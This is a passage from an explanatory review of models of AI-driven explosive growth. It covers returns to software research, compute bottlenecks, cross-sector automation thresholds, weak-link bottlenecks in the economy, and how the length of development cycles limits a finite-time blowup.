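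To estimate how quickly that share shrinks, Tadepalli uses the time horizon, the length of task that an AI completes half the time. The horizon has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and Tadepalli attributes a little under half of that growth to software. Longer tasks make up a shrinking part of research work, so each doubling automates about 60 percent of what remains. On these figures, the second requirement is comfortably met. Its equivalent of r is 3.45, with a 95 percent range of 0.60 to 8.22.

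Both requirements held in 49 percent of Tadepalli's 200,000 random draws. Tadepalli does not treat this as the probability of an explosion, because the data are too noisy and too old. The more robust result is that efficiency was the tighter constraint in 80 percent of the draws. An explosion occurred in none of the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency growth and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. But the model leaves out the computing that researchers use for experiments, which Tadepalli calls one of the biggest potential bottlenecks.

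### Whether research labour can replace experiments

AI researchers, like human ones, have to test their ideas. If a company doubles its AI workforce on a fixed stock of chips, the computing power available for experiments stays the same, so each researcher gets half as much.

Ho and Whitfill allow for this with a simple formula in which research effort is K^ε L^(1−ε). K is the computing used for experiments, L is the number of researchers, and ε is computing's share of research spending, which they put at about two thirds. With K fixed, doubling the number of researchers raises research effort by only 26 percent. A blowup now requires (1−ε)λ to be larger than β, so r has to be above 3 instead of above 1. They estimate r at 1.89 for language models, well below 3. In the example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, p drops from 1.1 to 0.7, and growth slows from the start.

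In this formula an extra chip and an extra researcher always keep the same relative importance, which may not be true. Economists measure how easily one input can replace another by the elasticity of substitution, σ. If labour becomes 1 percent more expensive relative to computing, and companies respond by using σ percent more computing per worker, a large σ means that the switch was easy. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that the condition for an explosion depends on σ:

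- If σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for missing chips, and the original condition, r above 1, still applies.
- If σ is exactly 1, research effort follows Ho and Whitfill's formula.
- If σ is below 1, even unlimited labour produces only a limited amount of research effort. An explosion then requires β to be negative, so that ideas get easier to find as AI advances. Whitfill and Wu find this implausible, because human researchers could then set off an explosion without any help from AI.

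To estimate σ, Whitfill and Wu collected 27 observations of staff, wages, computing and chip prices at OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to researchers over those years, and the companies used far more of it per employee. Taken at face value, this gives a σ of 2.58, which means companies can easily substitute labour and computing for each other.

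The second calculation assumes that researchers need experiments nearly as large as the best current models, so it measures computing by the number of such experiments a company can afford. Computing got cheaper, but the models grew so fast that the price of one experiment rose faster than wages. This calculation gives an estimate of −0.10 for σ. A negative σ makes no economic sense, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

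The data cannot show which answer is right. Whitfill and Wu had no direct figures for research computing, so they assumed that it was always a third of training computing, the ratio that a news outlet had reported for OpenAI in 2024. That assumption fixes the number of near-frontier experiments in advance, and they acknowledge that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong as a result. Adding the size of training runs to the calculation reversed the first estimate's answer, but should not have changed it if that estimate described research correctly.

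### Algorithmic gains that depend on larger training runs

Part of what looks like software progress may have come from adding chips. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in 2024 that better algorithms cut the computing needed to train a language model of a given quality 22,000-fold between 2012 and 2023. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to reproduce this gain by training small models with and without the period's main innovations. Together, the innovations they tested reduced the computing needed by a factor of only about 8. They added rough figures from other research for the innovations they could not test, which brought the total to less than 100.

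They traced much of the difference to the switch from LSTMs, an older type of neural network, to the transformers behind today's language models. The advantage of transformers grows with the size of the training run. To reach one level of performance, the LSTM needed 8 times as much computing as the transformer, and to reach a higher level it needed 29 times as much. Extrapolated to 2023 training budgets, the advantage is about 350-fold. A better balance between model size and training data, which also matters more in larger runs, adds a factor of 3.7. Together, these two changes account for 88 percent of the total 3,360-fold gain, measured on a logarithmic scale.

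The historical growth rate of efficiency is therefore probably too high to use for a loop on fixed chips. From 2017 on, companies that used transformers got a larger saving each year just by training larger models, and that source of growth stops when the stock of chips is fixed. Tadepalli's lowest figure for efficiency progress uses only the gains that Gundlach and colleagues found at every scale. Those gains amount to a growth rate of 0.09 a year, which would put r at about 0.1.

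That figure errs too far in the other direction, because the transformer was itself an algorithmic invention. A company could get the full benefit of another invention like it on the chips it already has. The estimate for 2023 is also a long extrapolation. The largest models in the experiments had 29 million parameters, and the training budgets of 2023 were about a million times those of the smallest runs used to fit the trend. Gundlach and colleagues also did not study progress after 2023, when reasoning models became an important source of it.

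The experiments also bear on the disagreement over σ. Gundlach and colleagues point out that an innovation that mainly helps large training runs can look unimpressive in a small one. If the most valuable discoveries are like this, AI researchers could not find them just by running many small tests, and the assumption behind the second estimate of σ would be closer to the truth.

### Replies to the computing objection

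Eth and Davidson accept that a shortage of computing and the time needed to train each new system would slow research, but they see ways to avoid both limits. Their main argument about computing is that better algorithms have also reduced the computing that experiments need. If A doubles, the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers and twice as many experiments at a given level of capability. Both inputs to research then double, so research effort doubles whatever the value of σ. The exponent returns to p = 1 + λ − β, and the condition for an explosion is again r above 1.

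The argument works if researchers can keep learning from experiments at a fixed level of capability, but not if each experiment has to be nearly as large as the company's best model. The company will use the same efficiency gains to make that model better, so a fixed stock of chips will allow the same number of near-frontier experiments as before, however good the algorithms become.

Another reply is that computing per researcher has varied by orders of magnitude over the history of AI, and a shortage of either has never halted progress. That would be surprising if researchers and raw computing were strong complements. It is weaker evidence about near-frontier experiments, because models have grown along with computing and so the number of these experiments has changed much less.

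Even if computing limits the pace of research, research could speed up a great deal before reaching that limit. *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2025) considers a case in which σ is about 0.83, so that labour and computing are mild complements. An unlimited supply of superintelligent AI researchers would then make software progress about 30 times faster than today. At that limit, research effort can no longer grow to offset the increasing difficulty of finding ideas, so progress slows. If β is 0.5 and efficiency was tripling every year before the speed-up, the first tenfold gain would take about seven weeks, but a thousandfold gain would take nearly two years. The loop would not blow up, but in those two years it would deliver gains that would take more than six years at today's pace.

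This seems a better guide than the smooth hyperbola. Most central estimates of r for AI software are between 1 and 2, and a modest penalty for scarce computing would push many of them below 1. A large initial speed-up does not require r to be above 1, though it would still require enough computing for experiments.

Ho and Whitfill think better statistics on past research will add little, and they propose experiments instead. A company could give groups of researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and compare how much each group discovers. It could also test how well algorithms developed in small training runs work in large ones. The second experiment requires a training run at the largest scale, which only a few companies can afford.

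## Growth when automation spreads across software, chips and the economy

The stock of chips can grow and improve, because AI can help design better chips and a richer economy can buy more of them. This eases the shortage of computing for experiments. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) combine these effects in one semi-endogenous growth model. They treat the economy as an innovation network, in which progress in one sector can make research in the others more productive, and work out when growth in the whole network becomes explosive.

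### Two loops that blow up only together

Take just two sectors, software and chips. Let S be algorithmic efficiency (the A of the earlier equations) and H the computing power that a dollar's worth of chips provides. If spending on chips stays constant, the amount of AI labour is S × H, because doubling either one doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run. Suppose that AI does all the research in both sectors and that λ is 1, so researchers never duplicate each other's work. The idea production function then gives

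growth rate of S = a·(S × H) / S^βS

growth rate of H = b·(S × H) / H^βH

where a and b are constants. To see the effect of the spillovers, let both βs be 1.5. If software improves and chips do not, each doubling of S doubles the research labour but makes new ideas 2.8 times as hard to find. The loop exponent p is 0.5, and progress slows. Chips on their own do no better. But if S and H double together, research labour quadruples, while ideas in each sector still get only 2.8 times as hard to find. Growth speeds up by about 40 percent with every doubling. Now p is 1.5, and there is a blowup.

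### The explosion condition

The full model adds an economic loop, in which output pays for more chips. AI labour becomes S × H × K, where K is the amount spent on chips and rises in proportion to output. The letter A now stands for technology in the rest of the economy, and each f is the share of tasks that AI does in a given activity. If AI labour rises by 1 percent, the increase leads to further AI labour in four ways:

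- **Production (fY).** Output eventually rises by fY percent and pays for that many more chips. There is no β here, because making more of an existing machine requires no new ideas.
- **Software research (fS/βS).** Research effort rises by fS percent. Efficiency then improves until the growing difficulty of finding ideas has cancelled the extra effort, which happens after a gain of fS/βS percent.
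- **Chip research (fH/βH).** The same reasoning applies to the computing power that each dollar buys.
- **All other research (fA/((1−α)βA)).** Technology improves by fA/βA percent and raises output. Some of that output becomes new buildings and machines, which raise output again. Dividing by 1−α, where α is the exponent on capital, accounts for this second effect.

Growth is explosive if these responses add up to more than the original 1 percent:

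fY + fS/βS + fH/βH + fA/((1−α)βA) > 1

If the sum is 0.8, the initial 1 percent leads to another 0.8 percent, then 0.64 percent, and so on, for a total of 5 percent. If the sum is 1.2, every round is larger than the last, as in an epidemic with a reproduction number above 1.

Davidson and colleagues use a βS of about 1, a βH of 0.2 and a βA of 3.1. The last two are close to the figures for Moore's law and the US economy, and the first is well within the wide range of estimates for software. With α at about a third, the condition gives these thresholds:

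| Where AI takes over tasks | Sum if AI did all of them | Share of tasks at which growth becomes explosive |
|---|---|---|
| Everywhere | 7.5 | 13% |
| Software and chip research | 6 | 17% |
| Chip research only | 5 | 20% |
| Software research only | 1 | 100% (borderline) |

Chip research dominates the sum because its β is so small. Ideas for better chips have become harder to find only slowly, so a small increase in research effort improves chips a lot. Fully automating all research outside software and chips would add only about 0.5 to the sum. The low thresholds therefore depend heavily on βH, a single number taken from the history of Moore's law. If βH were 0.4 instead of 0.2, explosive growth would require AI to do 40 percent of chip research if nothing else were automated, or 20 percent of tasks everywhere.

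### A blowup within six years

In a simple simulation calibrated to trends in AI progress, Davidson and colleagues assume that AI does all software research and 5 percent of the tasks in every other sector. The result is a blowup within six years. With their values, the sum is about 1.32, with 1 from software research, 0.25 from chip research, and 0.07 from everything else.

When AI does all software research and βS is 1, better software adds researchers exactly as fast as ideas get harder to find. The growth rate of S then depends only on the quality and quantity of chips. If software efficiency starts out growing at a rate that would triple it each year, and the computing power of the chips doubles every two years, software improves about four-billion-fold in six years, compared with about 700-fold if it simply tripled every year.

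That growth is superexponential, but it does not blow up in finite time as long as AI contributes nothing to the other sectors. The 5 percent adds feedback from AI to those sectors. With an exponent of 0.05, a billionfold increase in AI labour makes chip research 2.8 times as productive, which speeds up software further.

The margin is small, however. If βS were 1.5, the sum would be 0.99 and there would be no blowup. Some estimates for software are consistent with a β that high.

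### Crossing the threshold does not fix a date

The condition is a threshold like those usually associated with epidemics, but it comes from the same equation as the hyperbola. In a single sector where AI does a fixed share f of the research, p is 1 + f − β, so the ratio f/β exceeds 1 exactly when p exceeds 1, which is also when the equation predicts blowup at a finite date.

As with r in the software loop, the date of the blowup depends on more than the ratio. Suppose AI does 24 percent of chip research and there is no feedback from other sectors. If βH is 0.2, the ratio is 1.2, well above the threshold, but p is only 1.04. Starting from growth of 35 percent a year, the blowup is 71 years away. Now suppose AI does all software research and βS is 0.83. The ratio is again 1.2, but p is 1.17, and if efficiency is tripling every year, the blowup comes in about five and a half years.

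An economy could cross the 20 percent threshold for chip research and show almost no acceleration for decades, so the threshold is less alarming than it looks.

### Why output can stay tied to the slowest task

Using f as an exponent means assuming that the elasticity of substitution between tasks, σ, is 1. Under this assumption, enough AI labour on some tasks can make up for any shortage of people on the others, so a billionfold increase in AI labour could nearly triple the output of chip research while people still did 95 percent of the tasks. Many growth economists think the assumption is wrong.

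Aghion, Jones and Jones (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, point out that with an elasticity of 1, the spread of automation should have raised both growth and the share of income going to owners of capital, but both were roughly stable in the United States for most of the 20th century. They instead assume that tasks are complements, with an elasticity below 1. When machines make some goods very cheap, people do not buy enough more of them to offset the lower price, so a larger share of spending goes to whatever still needs human labour. Economists call this Baumol's cost disease. Growth then depends on what is "essential and yet hard to improve".

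In one simulation, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining human tasks every year. Growth settles at a steady rate, and workers still earn about two thirds of all income when machines do almost all tasks.

A project with two steps of six months each shows the arithmetic. If a machine does one step instantly, the project still takes six months, so even an infinitely fast machine only doubles the speed. This example corresponds to an elasticity of one half. Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, give a general formula. If machines become infinitely productive at tasks that account for a share s of the economy, and nothing else changes, output is multiplied by

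(1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ))

They apply it to software, which is about 2 percent of US output, and to half of all human labour, which is about a third of output and is meant to represent all cognitive work.

| Elasticity σ | Infinite productivity in software | Infinite productivity in all cognitive work |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 1.01 times current output | 1.2 times |
| 0.5 | 1.02 times | 1.5 times |
| 0.75 | 1.06 times | 3.4 times |
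| 1 | no limit | no limit |

The calculation treats displaced workers as idle. If they moved to the remaining tasks and were fully useful there, the gain from automating cognitive work at an elasticity of 0.3 could approach 80 percent, but it would still be finite.

Jones and Tonetti choose an elasticity of 0.3 partly because most studies find that companies cannot easily replace labour with capital. More strikingly, the share of income that computers earn in US private business fell from about 4.3 percent around 2000 to 3.0 percent recently. With an elasticity of 1, cheaper computing would have left that share unchanged, and the spread of computers to new tasks would have raised it. Charles Jones makes the same point in an essay quoted in Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026). He notes that a desk now holds roughly 100 million times the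 computing power of the best machines of the early 1970s, but the person sitting at it is not 100 million times more productive.

### Bottlenecks in research

Research has slow tasks too. Jones (2026) notes in *A.I. and Our Economic Future* that computers invert matrices very quickly, but people must still decide which matrix to invert. Benjamin Jones (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development*, estimates how much such tasks matter, using an elasticity of one half. That figure is the median across hundreds of scientific fields in an earlier study that compared research teams with different members, so it is indirect evidence about machines.

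About a third of research spending goes on things other than labour. If AI made all of these infinitely productive, research would go 2.25 times as fast. Having only the other two thirds of the work left to do would speed research up 1.5 times, and spending the freed money on that work would multiply the speed by another 1.5. But many of these non-labour inputs are microscopes, particle accelerators and buildings. If AI could replace only half of the inputs, research would go 1.44 times as fast.

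The limit on research speed rises much further when AI also takes over human tasks. With infinitely productive machines, automating a quarter of human research tasks raises the limit to 4 times the current speed, and automating 90 percent raises it to 225 times. A tenfold speed-up requires AI to take over about half of the human tasks, however well it performs the rest. Benjamin Jones expects large differences between fields. Almost every task in pure mathematics or software design is cognitive, so progress there could become far faster, while drug development and particle physics depend much more on experiments.

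This partly supports the assumption that AI could do all software research, but not combining that assumption with a fixed 5 percent of chip research. At an elasticity of 0.3, automating 5 percent of an activity cannot raise its output by more than about 8 percent, no matter how much AI labour is available. At that elasticity, the billionfold increase that nearly tripled chip research in the simulation would have almost no effect.

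### Jones and Tonetti's simulated futures

Weak links do not rule out a blowup. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy in which machines take over tasks in production and research, and better ideas make it profitable to automate more. They run the simulation at two speeds.

Since 1950, machines in US private business have improved relative to people by 3.6 percentage points a year. If that continues, growth rises from 2 percent to only 2.5 percent by 2075, and income per person in 2060 is 13 percent higher than with constant growth. The results look the same for about 75 years whether machines eventually do every task or people always have to do the last 3 percent.

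If machines throughout the economy improved as fast as those in the computer industry, which improve 9.5 percentage points a year faster than people, economic growth would start at 4.2 percent, pass 6 percent by 2030 and approach 10 percent by 2040. Income would become infinite shortly before 2060, unless some essential tasks always require people.

This model has a threshold as well. Jones and Tonetti calculate a single measure of feedback, Φ, that includes the effect of further automation. If Φ is below 1, long-run growth in income per person is

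Φn/(1−Φ)

where n is population growth. With n at 1 percent a year, a Φ of 0.5 gives growth of 1 percent, a Φ of 0.8 gives 4 percent, and a Φ of 0.95 gives 19 percent. At 1 the formula breaks down, and growth explodes. The approach to the threshold is thus itself a huge change, although the economy can take a very long time to reach its long-run rate.

Φ is 0.95 in the private business case and 2.06 in the computer case. The private business figure is sensitive to the assumed elasticity. In a January 2026 draft, two months earlier, Jones and Tonetti used an elasticity of 0.5 instead of 0.3 and obtained a Φ of 1.4 from much the same history. The revision moved the US economy from above the threshold to below it, yet both versions show very slow acceleration over the next few decades. Acceleration is slow even with the January value of Φ because blowup is still distant. Substituting 1.4 for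 p in the formula for the time to blowup, with growth of 1.4 percent a year, gives about 178 years.

Another weak point is the paper's measure of past automation, which relies on ChatGPT to list the tasks in each industry and estimate how far machines had taken them over at different dates. The paper itself calls this step "heroic". Halving ChatGPT's estimate of the automation rate reduces the measured advantage of machines over people in private business from 3.6 points a year to 0.1.

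### The race between automation and bottlenecks

Davidson and colleagues reply that bottlenecks do not overturn their result if AI takes over further tasks fast enough. The growth models the sceptics use lead to the same conclusion. Once machines are so productive that only the human tasks limit output, automating some of those tasks raises the limit, because workers can concentrate on the rest. At an elasticity σ of 0.3, halving the share of tasks left to people raises the limit 2.7-fold. If machines take over a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, the limit grows by roughly x/(1−σ) a year, or about 1.4x.

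The result therefore depends on how large x is. In Jones and Tonetti's private business case, machines initially take over 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, which raises the limit by about 2.4 percent a year. In the computer case, they take over 4 percent, which raises it by about 5.7 percent. Tadepalli estimates a much faster rate for AI research, where each doubling of the time horizon automates about 60 percent of the remaining tasks. If the horizon keeps doubling every 131 days, AI would take over about 92 percent of the remaining tasks in a year, and the limit would rise nearly 40-fold.

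Aghion and colleagues acknowledge a similar possibility in a footnote. If automation is fast enough relative to investment, capital's share of income can approach 100 percent, and scarce human labour no longer holds growth back.

Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), a blog post about a later draft of Jones and Tonetti's work, attributes nearly all of the disagreement to this speed. It forecasts that general-purpose robots will match human workers around 2030 and that growth will reach at least 30 percent a year by 2040, compared with 13 percent in the draft's fastest scenario. The post argues that AI that transfers learning between tasks has broken with the historical pace of automation, and that data ending between 2017 and 2023 would not show this. Some bottlenecks, such as energy, would remain, but the elasticity between human and machine tasks would stop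 mattering once people were no longer the weak link.

Both sides' conclusions depend mostly on how fast they assume automation proceeds. In Jones and Tonetti's approximation, Φ passes 1 when machines take over slightly more than 1.7 percent of the remaining tasks each year, so they and Davidson's group disagree less about whether a threshold exists than about how fast the economy would move beyond it. With weak links, a blowup within six years would require AI's 5 percent share of chip research and production to rise quickly throughout those years. The time-horizon trend makes rapid automation of software research plausible, but it is poor evidence about building and running chip factories because it measures tasks done on a computer.

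## How the length of a development cycle limits explosive growth

The models so far assume continuous feedback, in which an improvement in AI speeds up research as soon as someone finds it. In practice, an improvement may have to wait for experiments, new software or a training run that lasts months. The main result of the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* is that growth cannot blow up unless the generation time, the time from an improvement in AI to its use in producing the next one, shrinks towards zero.

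### Superexponential growth without a blowup

Suppose that the speed of progress is some function f of the level already reached, so that dA/dt = f(A). Adding up the time that each small rise takes, as for kA^p, gives the time from today's level A₀ to infinity:

∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to infinity

A blows up if this integral is finite and f(A) is positive at every level, so that progress never stalls on the way. When f(A) is kA^p, all superexponential growth ends in a blowup. Ord's main counterexample comes from outside the family:

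dA/dt = A log A

The growth rate of A is log A, which rises without limit, so growth is superexponential. But log A only grows exponentially, so A remains finite at every date. If A starts at 10 and log A doubles every year, A reaches 100 after one year, 10,000 after two, 100 million after three and 10 quadrillion after four.

This equation could apply if A were the number of AI researchers and each one's productivity rose slowly with their number, in proportion to log A. The futurist Ray Kurzweil preferred it for a similar reason, and because he found it hard to see how a finite world could produce infinite knowledge. But the case is narrow, because growth can fall below exponential if ideas get even slightly harder to find, and replacing log A with (log A)² brings back the blowup.

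The example matters mainly because it shows that a measured loop exponent p above 1 does not guarantee a blowup. Estimates of p from this curve are about 1.14 when A is a thousand and 1.07 when A is a million, and they stay above 1 at every level, yet there is no blowup. Jafari, Ozcinar and Anbarjafari (2025) use the same integral condition in *A Mathematical Framework for AI Singularity* and propose testing for runaway growth by estimating this kind of local exponent from records of AI progress. Ord considers an exponent above 1 only limited evidence for a blowup, because the condition depends on f at every level up to infinity.

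### Growth in separate cycles

Ord then replaces continuous time with cycles. If Aₙ is the level after n cycles, the next level is

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + f(Aₙ)

Suppose f(A) = A² and A starts at 1. The continuous equation reaches infinity after one unit of time. If each cycle takes one unit of time, A is only 2 at that point, and the next cycles take it to 6, 42, 1,806, 3.3 million and 10.7 trillion. A never becomes infinite, because only a finite number of cycles can end before any given date and each adds a finite amount. This remains true if f grows faster, or if the cycles get shorter but never fall below some minimum length.

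A falling doubling time can make a blowup look close even when development cycles are not getting shorter. If every cycle in the example lasts three months, the average doubling time is 3 months in the first cycle, then 1.9, 1.1 and 0.6 months. It falls only because each cycle contains more doublings than the last, while the number of cycles stays at four a year.

When cycles vary in length, a blowup requires two things. If Tₙ is the length of the nth cycle and ΔAₙ is the gain it brings, *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* proves that A blows up if and only if

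- the cycle lengths T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … add up to a finite total, and
- the gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … add up to infinity.

For A to blow up in finite time, the cycle lengths must add up to a finite total and the gains must add up to infinity. Infinitely many cycles then end before a definite date, and A has passed every finite level by that date. Cycles of 1 year, 1/2 year, 1/3 year and so on add up to infinity, so A cannot blow up in finite time, however large the gain from each cycle. If the nth cycle instead lasts 1/n^1.01 years, the total is about 100 years, and A blows up at the end of that time even if the gains shrink as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on.

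### Solomonoff's and Moravec's shrinking cycles

The doubling example in *The time scale of artificial intelligence* (Solomonoff, 1985) meets both conditions. Each cycle doubles computing speed, so the gains add up to infinity, and each cycle takes half as long as the last, so the total time is four years.

The roboticist Hans Moravec built a similar model from two quantities, knowledge and computer speed, in *Simple Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity* (1999). In the model, each addition to knowledge multiplies computer speed. While a constant number of people do the research, knowledge grows at a constant rate and speed grows exponentially, as under Moore's law. Once computers do the research, knowledge grows at a rate proportional to their speed V, which gives dV/dt = V², a loop exponent of 2.

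Much weaker feedback is enough to cause finite-time blowup. Moravec (2003), in *SIMPLER Equations for Vinge's Technological Singularity*, writes the exponent as (n+1)/n and shows that growth starting from a level of 1 blows up at time n. A must double n times before its proportional growth rate doubles. With p = 1.1, n is 10, so the blowup comes ten time units after the start.

Solomonoff and Moravec used continuous equations, but their argument also works with discrete cycles, because faster computers make each cycle shorter. The difficulty is that each cycle has to include designing and manufacturing faster chips, and in Solomonoff's sequence the tenth doubling takes about a day and a half, the twentieth two minutes and the thirtieth a tenth of a second.

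### From human pace to machine pace

Ord thinks it very unlikely that generation times can get arbitrarily close to zero. An AI can redesign its own scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first stage of training, in which a model learns from a large body of data, takes months, and replacing today's chip-printing technology could take decades. The shortest loops change only a small part of what makes an AI good at research, so he expects their gains to run out quickly if nothing else improves.

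If cycles have a minimum length and each one raises A by a constant percentage, growth goes through four stages:

1. A grows exponentially at the pace of human research.
2. AI takes over more of the work and the cycles get shorter, so growth is superexponential.
3. The cycles reach their minimum length, and growth is exponential again, at a much faster machine pace.
4. A approaches a ceiling and levels off along a logistic curve.

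If no cycle in Solomonoff's example can take less than a month, the first five doublings still take 24, 12, 6, 3 and 1.5 months. After that, A doubles every month, which is about 4,000-fold growth a year. If the ceiling is a million times the starting level, growth visibly slows a little over a year after the monthly doublings begin.

The exponential, the hyperbola and the logistic curve are then stages of one process, and a curve that fits one stage well is little help in predicting the next. A hyperbola fitted to the second stage would predict a blowup that does not happen. It also would not fit the whole of that stage, because the growth rate rises more slowly as the cycles approach their minimum length.

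A growth rate can rise steadily without causing a blowup. Ord gives the example of an AI measure that grows by 10 percent in one month, 20 percent in the next and 30 percent in the third. If the growth rate keeps rising by 10 percentage points a month, the measure is about 310 times its starting level after a year and about 81 million times after two, but it is always finite.

### Measures that reach infinity at perfect reliability

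The shape of a growth curve depends on the measure, as with chess ratings, but whether the curve blows up depends less on that choice. If A reaches infinity at some date, so does log A. However, a measure with a maximum cannot blow up, even if another measure of the same growth does.

*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* uses the mean time between failures as an example. When a system stops making mistakes, this time becomes infinite, while its share of correct answers reaches 100 percent. Similarly, the first mathematical description of a black hole contained an infinity at the black hole's edge, and physicists took decades to establish that this came only from the choice of coordinates.

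The time horizon, which the evaluation organisation METR uses to track AI progress, has the same property. It is the length of task that an AI completes half the time. Suppose an AI has the same chance of failing in every hour of a task. If it gets through each hour 90 percent of the time, its time horizon is 6.6 hours. At 99 percent the horizon is 69 hours, and at 99.9 percent it is 693 hours, so the last improvement multiplies the horizon by ten even though it is less than one percentage point. At 100 percent the horizon is infinite.

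An infinite horizon would mean perfect reliability on the kinds of computer tasks METR uses. An AI could achieve that and still be poor at learning from experience or from a few examples. It would not necessarily do research any faster either, because the horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can manage, not how quickly it works. Ord also mentions in a footnote that METR's tasks take people no more than 16 hours, so its current test cannot measure much longer horizons.

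In these models, A usually means algorithmic efficiency, which could blow up while AI remained worse than people at some kinds of work. Much recent progress has come from training on problems whose answers a computer can check, and even unlimited computing power might not produce the same progress where nobody has a clean way to score the answers. However, the models count only the growth in AI labour and leave out improvements in intelligence, so Ord also regards them as something of a lower bound.

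### How much a delay slows growth

In *The Singularity Has a Distribution*, Li, Gao and colleagues (2026) add a fixed delay to the equation for AI that improves its own software. AI research labour depends on the software level, A, some months earlier, while the difficulty of finding new ideas depends on its present level. They prove that any fixed delay removes the blowup, however high the returns to research, r. If r is above 1, growth is still superexponential, and log A is eventually multiplied by r in each delay period. With r at 1.39 and a delay of three months, log A doubles about every 6.4 months.

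The delay makes a large difference even while A is still finite. Li and colleagues give an example in which A starts out growing about 15 percent a month. Without a delay, A rises a thousandfold in fifteen and a half months and blows up about a month later. With a three-month delay, A has risen only about tenfold by that blowup date and takes about 33 months to rise a thousandfold. At a constant 15 percent a month, the thousandfold rise would take 45 months.

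Companies could, however, shorten the delay. *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by the research organisation Forethought, points out that companies can use better algorithms to speed up training instead of improving the model. If training becomes twice as efficient, a company can train an equally capable model in half the time, provided it can spread the work over enough chips. Forethought estimates that software must double about five times before research on it goes twice as fast. One more doubling would halve the training time too, so the whole cycle would go twice as fast after six doublings. That lowers p only from 1.2 to 1.17. In a more extreme scenario, where research speed doubles after one software doubling, the whole cycle goes twice as fast after two, and p falls from 2 to 1.5.

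The delay is longer if AI takes over research before companies have shortened their training runs. Forethought's simulation of this case gives the following times to a blowup:

| Software doublings needed to double the pace of research | No retraining | First training run of 30 days | First training run of 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
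| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

Every case still blows up because the simulation sets no minimum time for making a better model. Ord and Forethought therefore agree on much of the mathematics. The important questions are how short the cycles can get and how far A rises before they stop getting shorter.

### How long the cycles are now

A finite-time blowup requires training to get shorter, but pretraining has been getting longer. Epoch AI, a research institute, finds that training times for the largest language models have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. OpenAI's GPT-4 took 90 to 100 days to train, according to leaked data reported in Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*

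Training runs are long partly by choice, and companies would have a reason to shorten them if progress sped up, at least until they hit a technical limit. A company that waits before starting a run can use better algorithms and cheaper chips. Epoch AI calculates that a run longer than about nine months is therefore not worthwhile, and expects the largest runs to reach that length around 2027. The calculation assumes that algorithms improve threefold a year and chips 1.35-fold for the same price. In a simple model of this trade-off, the longest worthwhile run is 1 divided by the combined growth rate, which gives 8.6 months. If algorithms improved ten times as fast, it would be about one month.

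Not every improvement needs a new pretraining run. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, OpenAI built o1, o3 and the GPT-5 series on the same base model, GPT-4o, and for 18 months its gains came from post-training, the training a model receives after pretraining. This weakens the argument that the faster loops soon stop producing gains. However, people still did much of the work in those loops, and 18 months of progress does not show how far post-training could go on its own. The companies' own cycle times would be much better evidence, and Ord suggests that companies should have to report them.

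### When the continuous equation is good enough

A process that runs in cycles can look continuous if the cycles are short. For example, the howl of a microphone too close to its loudspeaker builds up in steps that are usually too brief to hear. For AI, the continuous equation fails by the time the growth it predicts in one cycle is as large as A. The table shows when this happens if p is 1.2 and A starts out tripling every year, in which case the equation predicts a blowup after about four and a half years.

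| Length of each cycle | Rise in A by the time the equation fails | Time then left to the predicted blowup |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 640-fold | 15 months |
| 1 month | 155,000-fold | 5 months |
| 1 week | 240 million-fold | 5 weeks |
| 1 day | 4 trillion-fold | 5 days |

Ord acknowledges that his classification depends on what happens as A goes to infinity, and that every real process will leave the model before then. The minimum cycle length is therefore more informative than whether the equation has a blowup. If improvements have to wait for three-month training runs, the hyperbola is a poor guide beyond a rise of a few hundredfold. It could describe almost any rise that matters in practice if AI systems can keep improving through daily updates to their scaffolds or weights, though the theorem still rules out an infinite rise.

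Progress can still be fast when development cycles have a minimum length. In Solomonoff's example, a one-month minimum delays a thousandfold rise by only three and a half months, to just over four years after the start. A millionfold rise takes a little over five years instead of four.

In an interview with Wiblin (2026), Ord said that AI's work on its own improvement probably won't set off an intelligence explosion, but he does not conclude that this work would be safe. If AI made research ten times faster and the growth curve otherwise kept its shape, each year would bring as much progress as humans alone would make in a decade.

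## The threshold model of self-amplifying AI research

Growth does not run away if each gain leads to a smaller one, however short the development cycles are. Programmers can run an optimising compiler, a program that makes other programs faster, on its own code. Yampolskiy (2015), in *From Seed AI to Technological Singularity via Recursively Self-Improving Software*, suggests that the first pass might make the compiler 20 percent more efficient and the second 3 percent, with no further gains after a few more passes. In a threshold model, improvements die out like this when the feedback is below a critical strength and build on one another when it is above.

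### The nuclear pile

The comparison with a nuclear reactor is older than the field of AI. Turing (1950), in *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, likened most human minds to a pile of uranium below the critical size, because an idea presented to them produces on average less than one idea in reply. In a few minds, an idea can lead to a whole theory, and Turing asked whether a machine could do the same.

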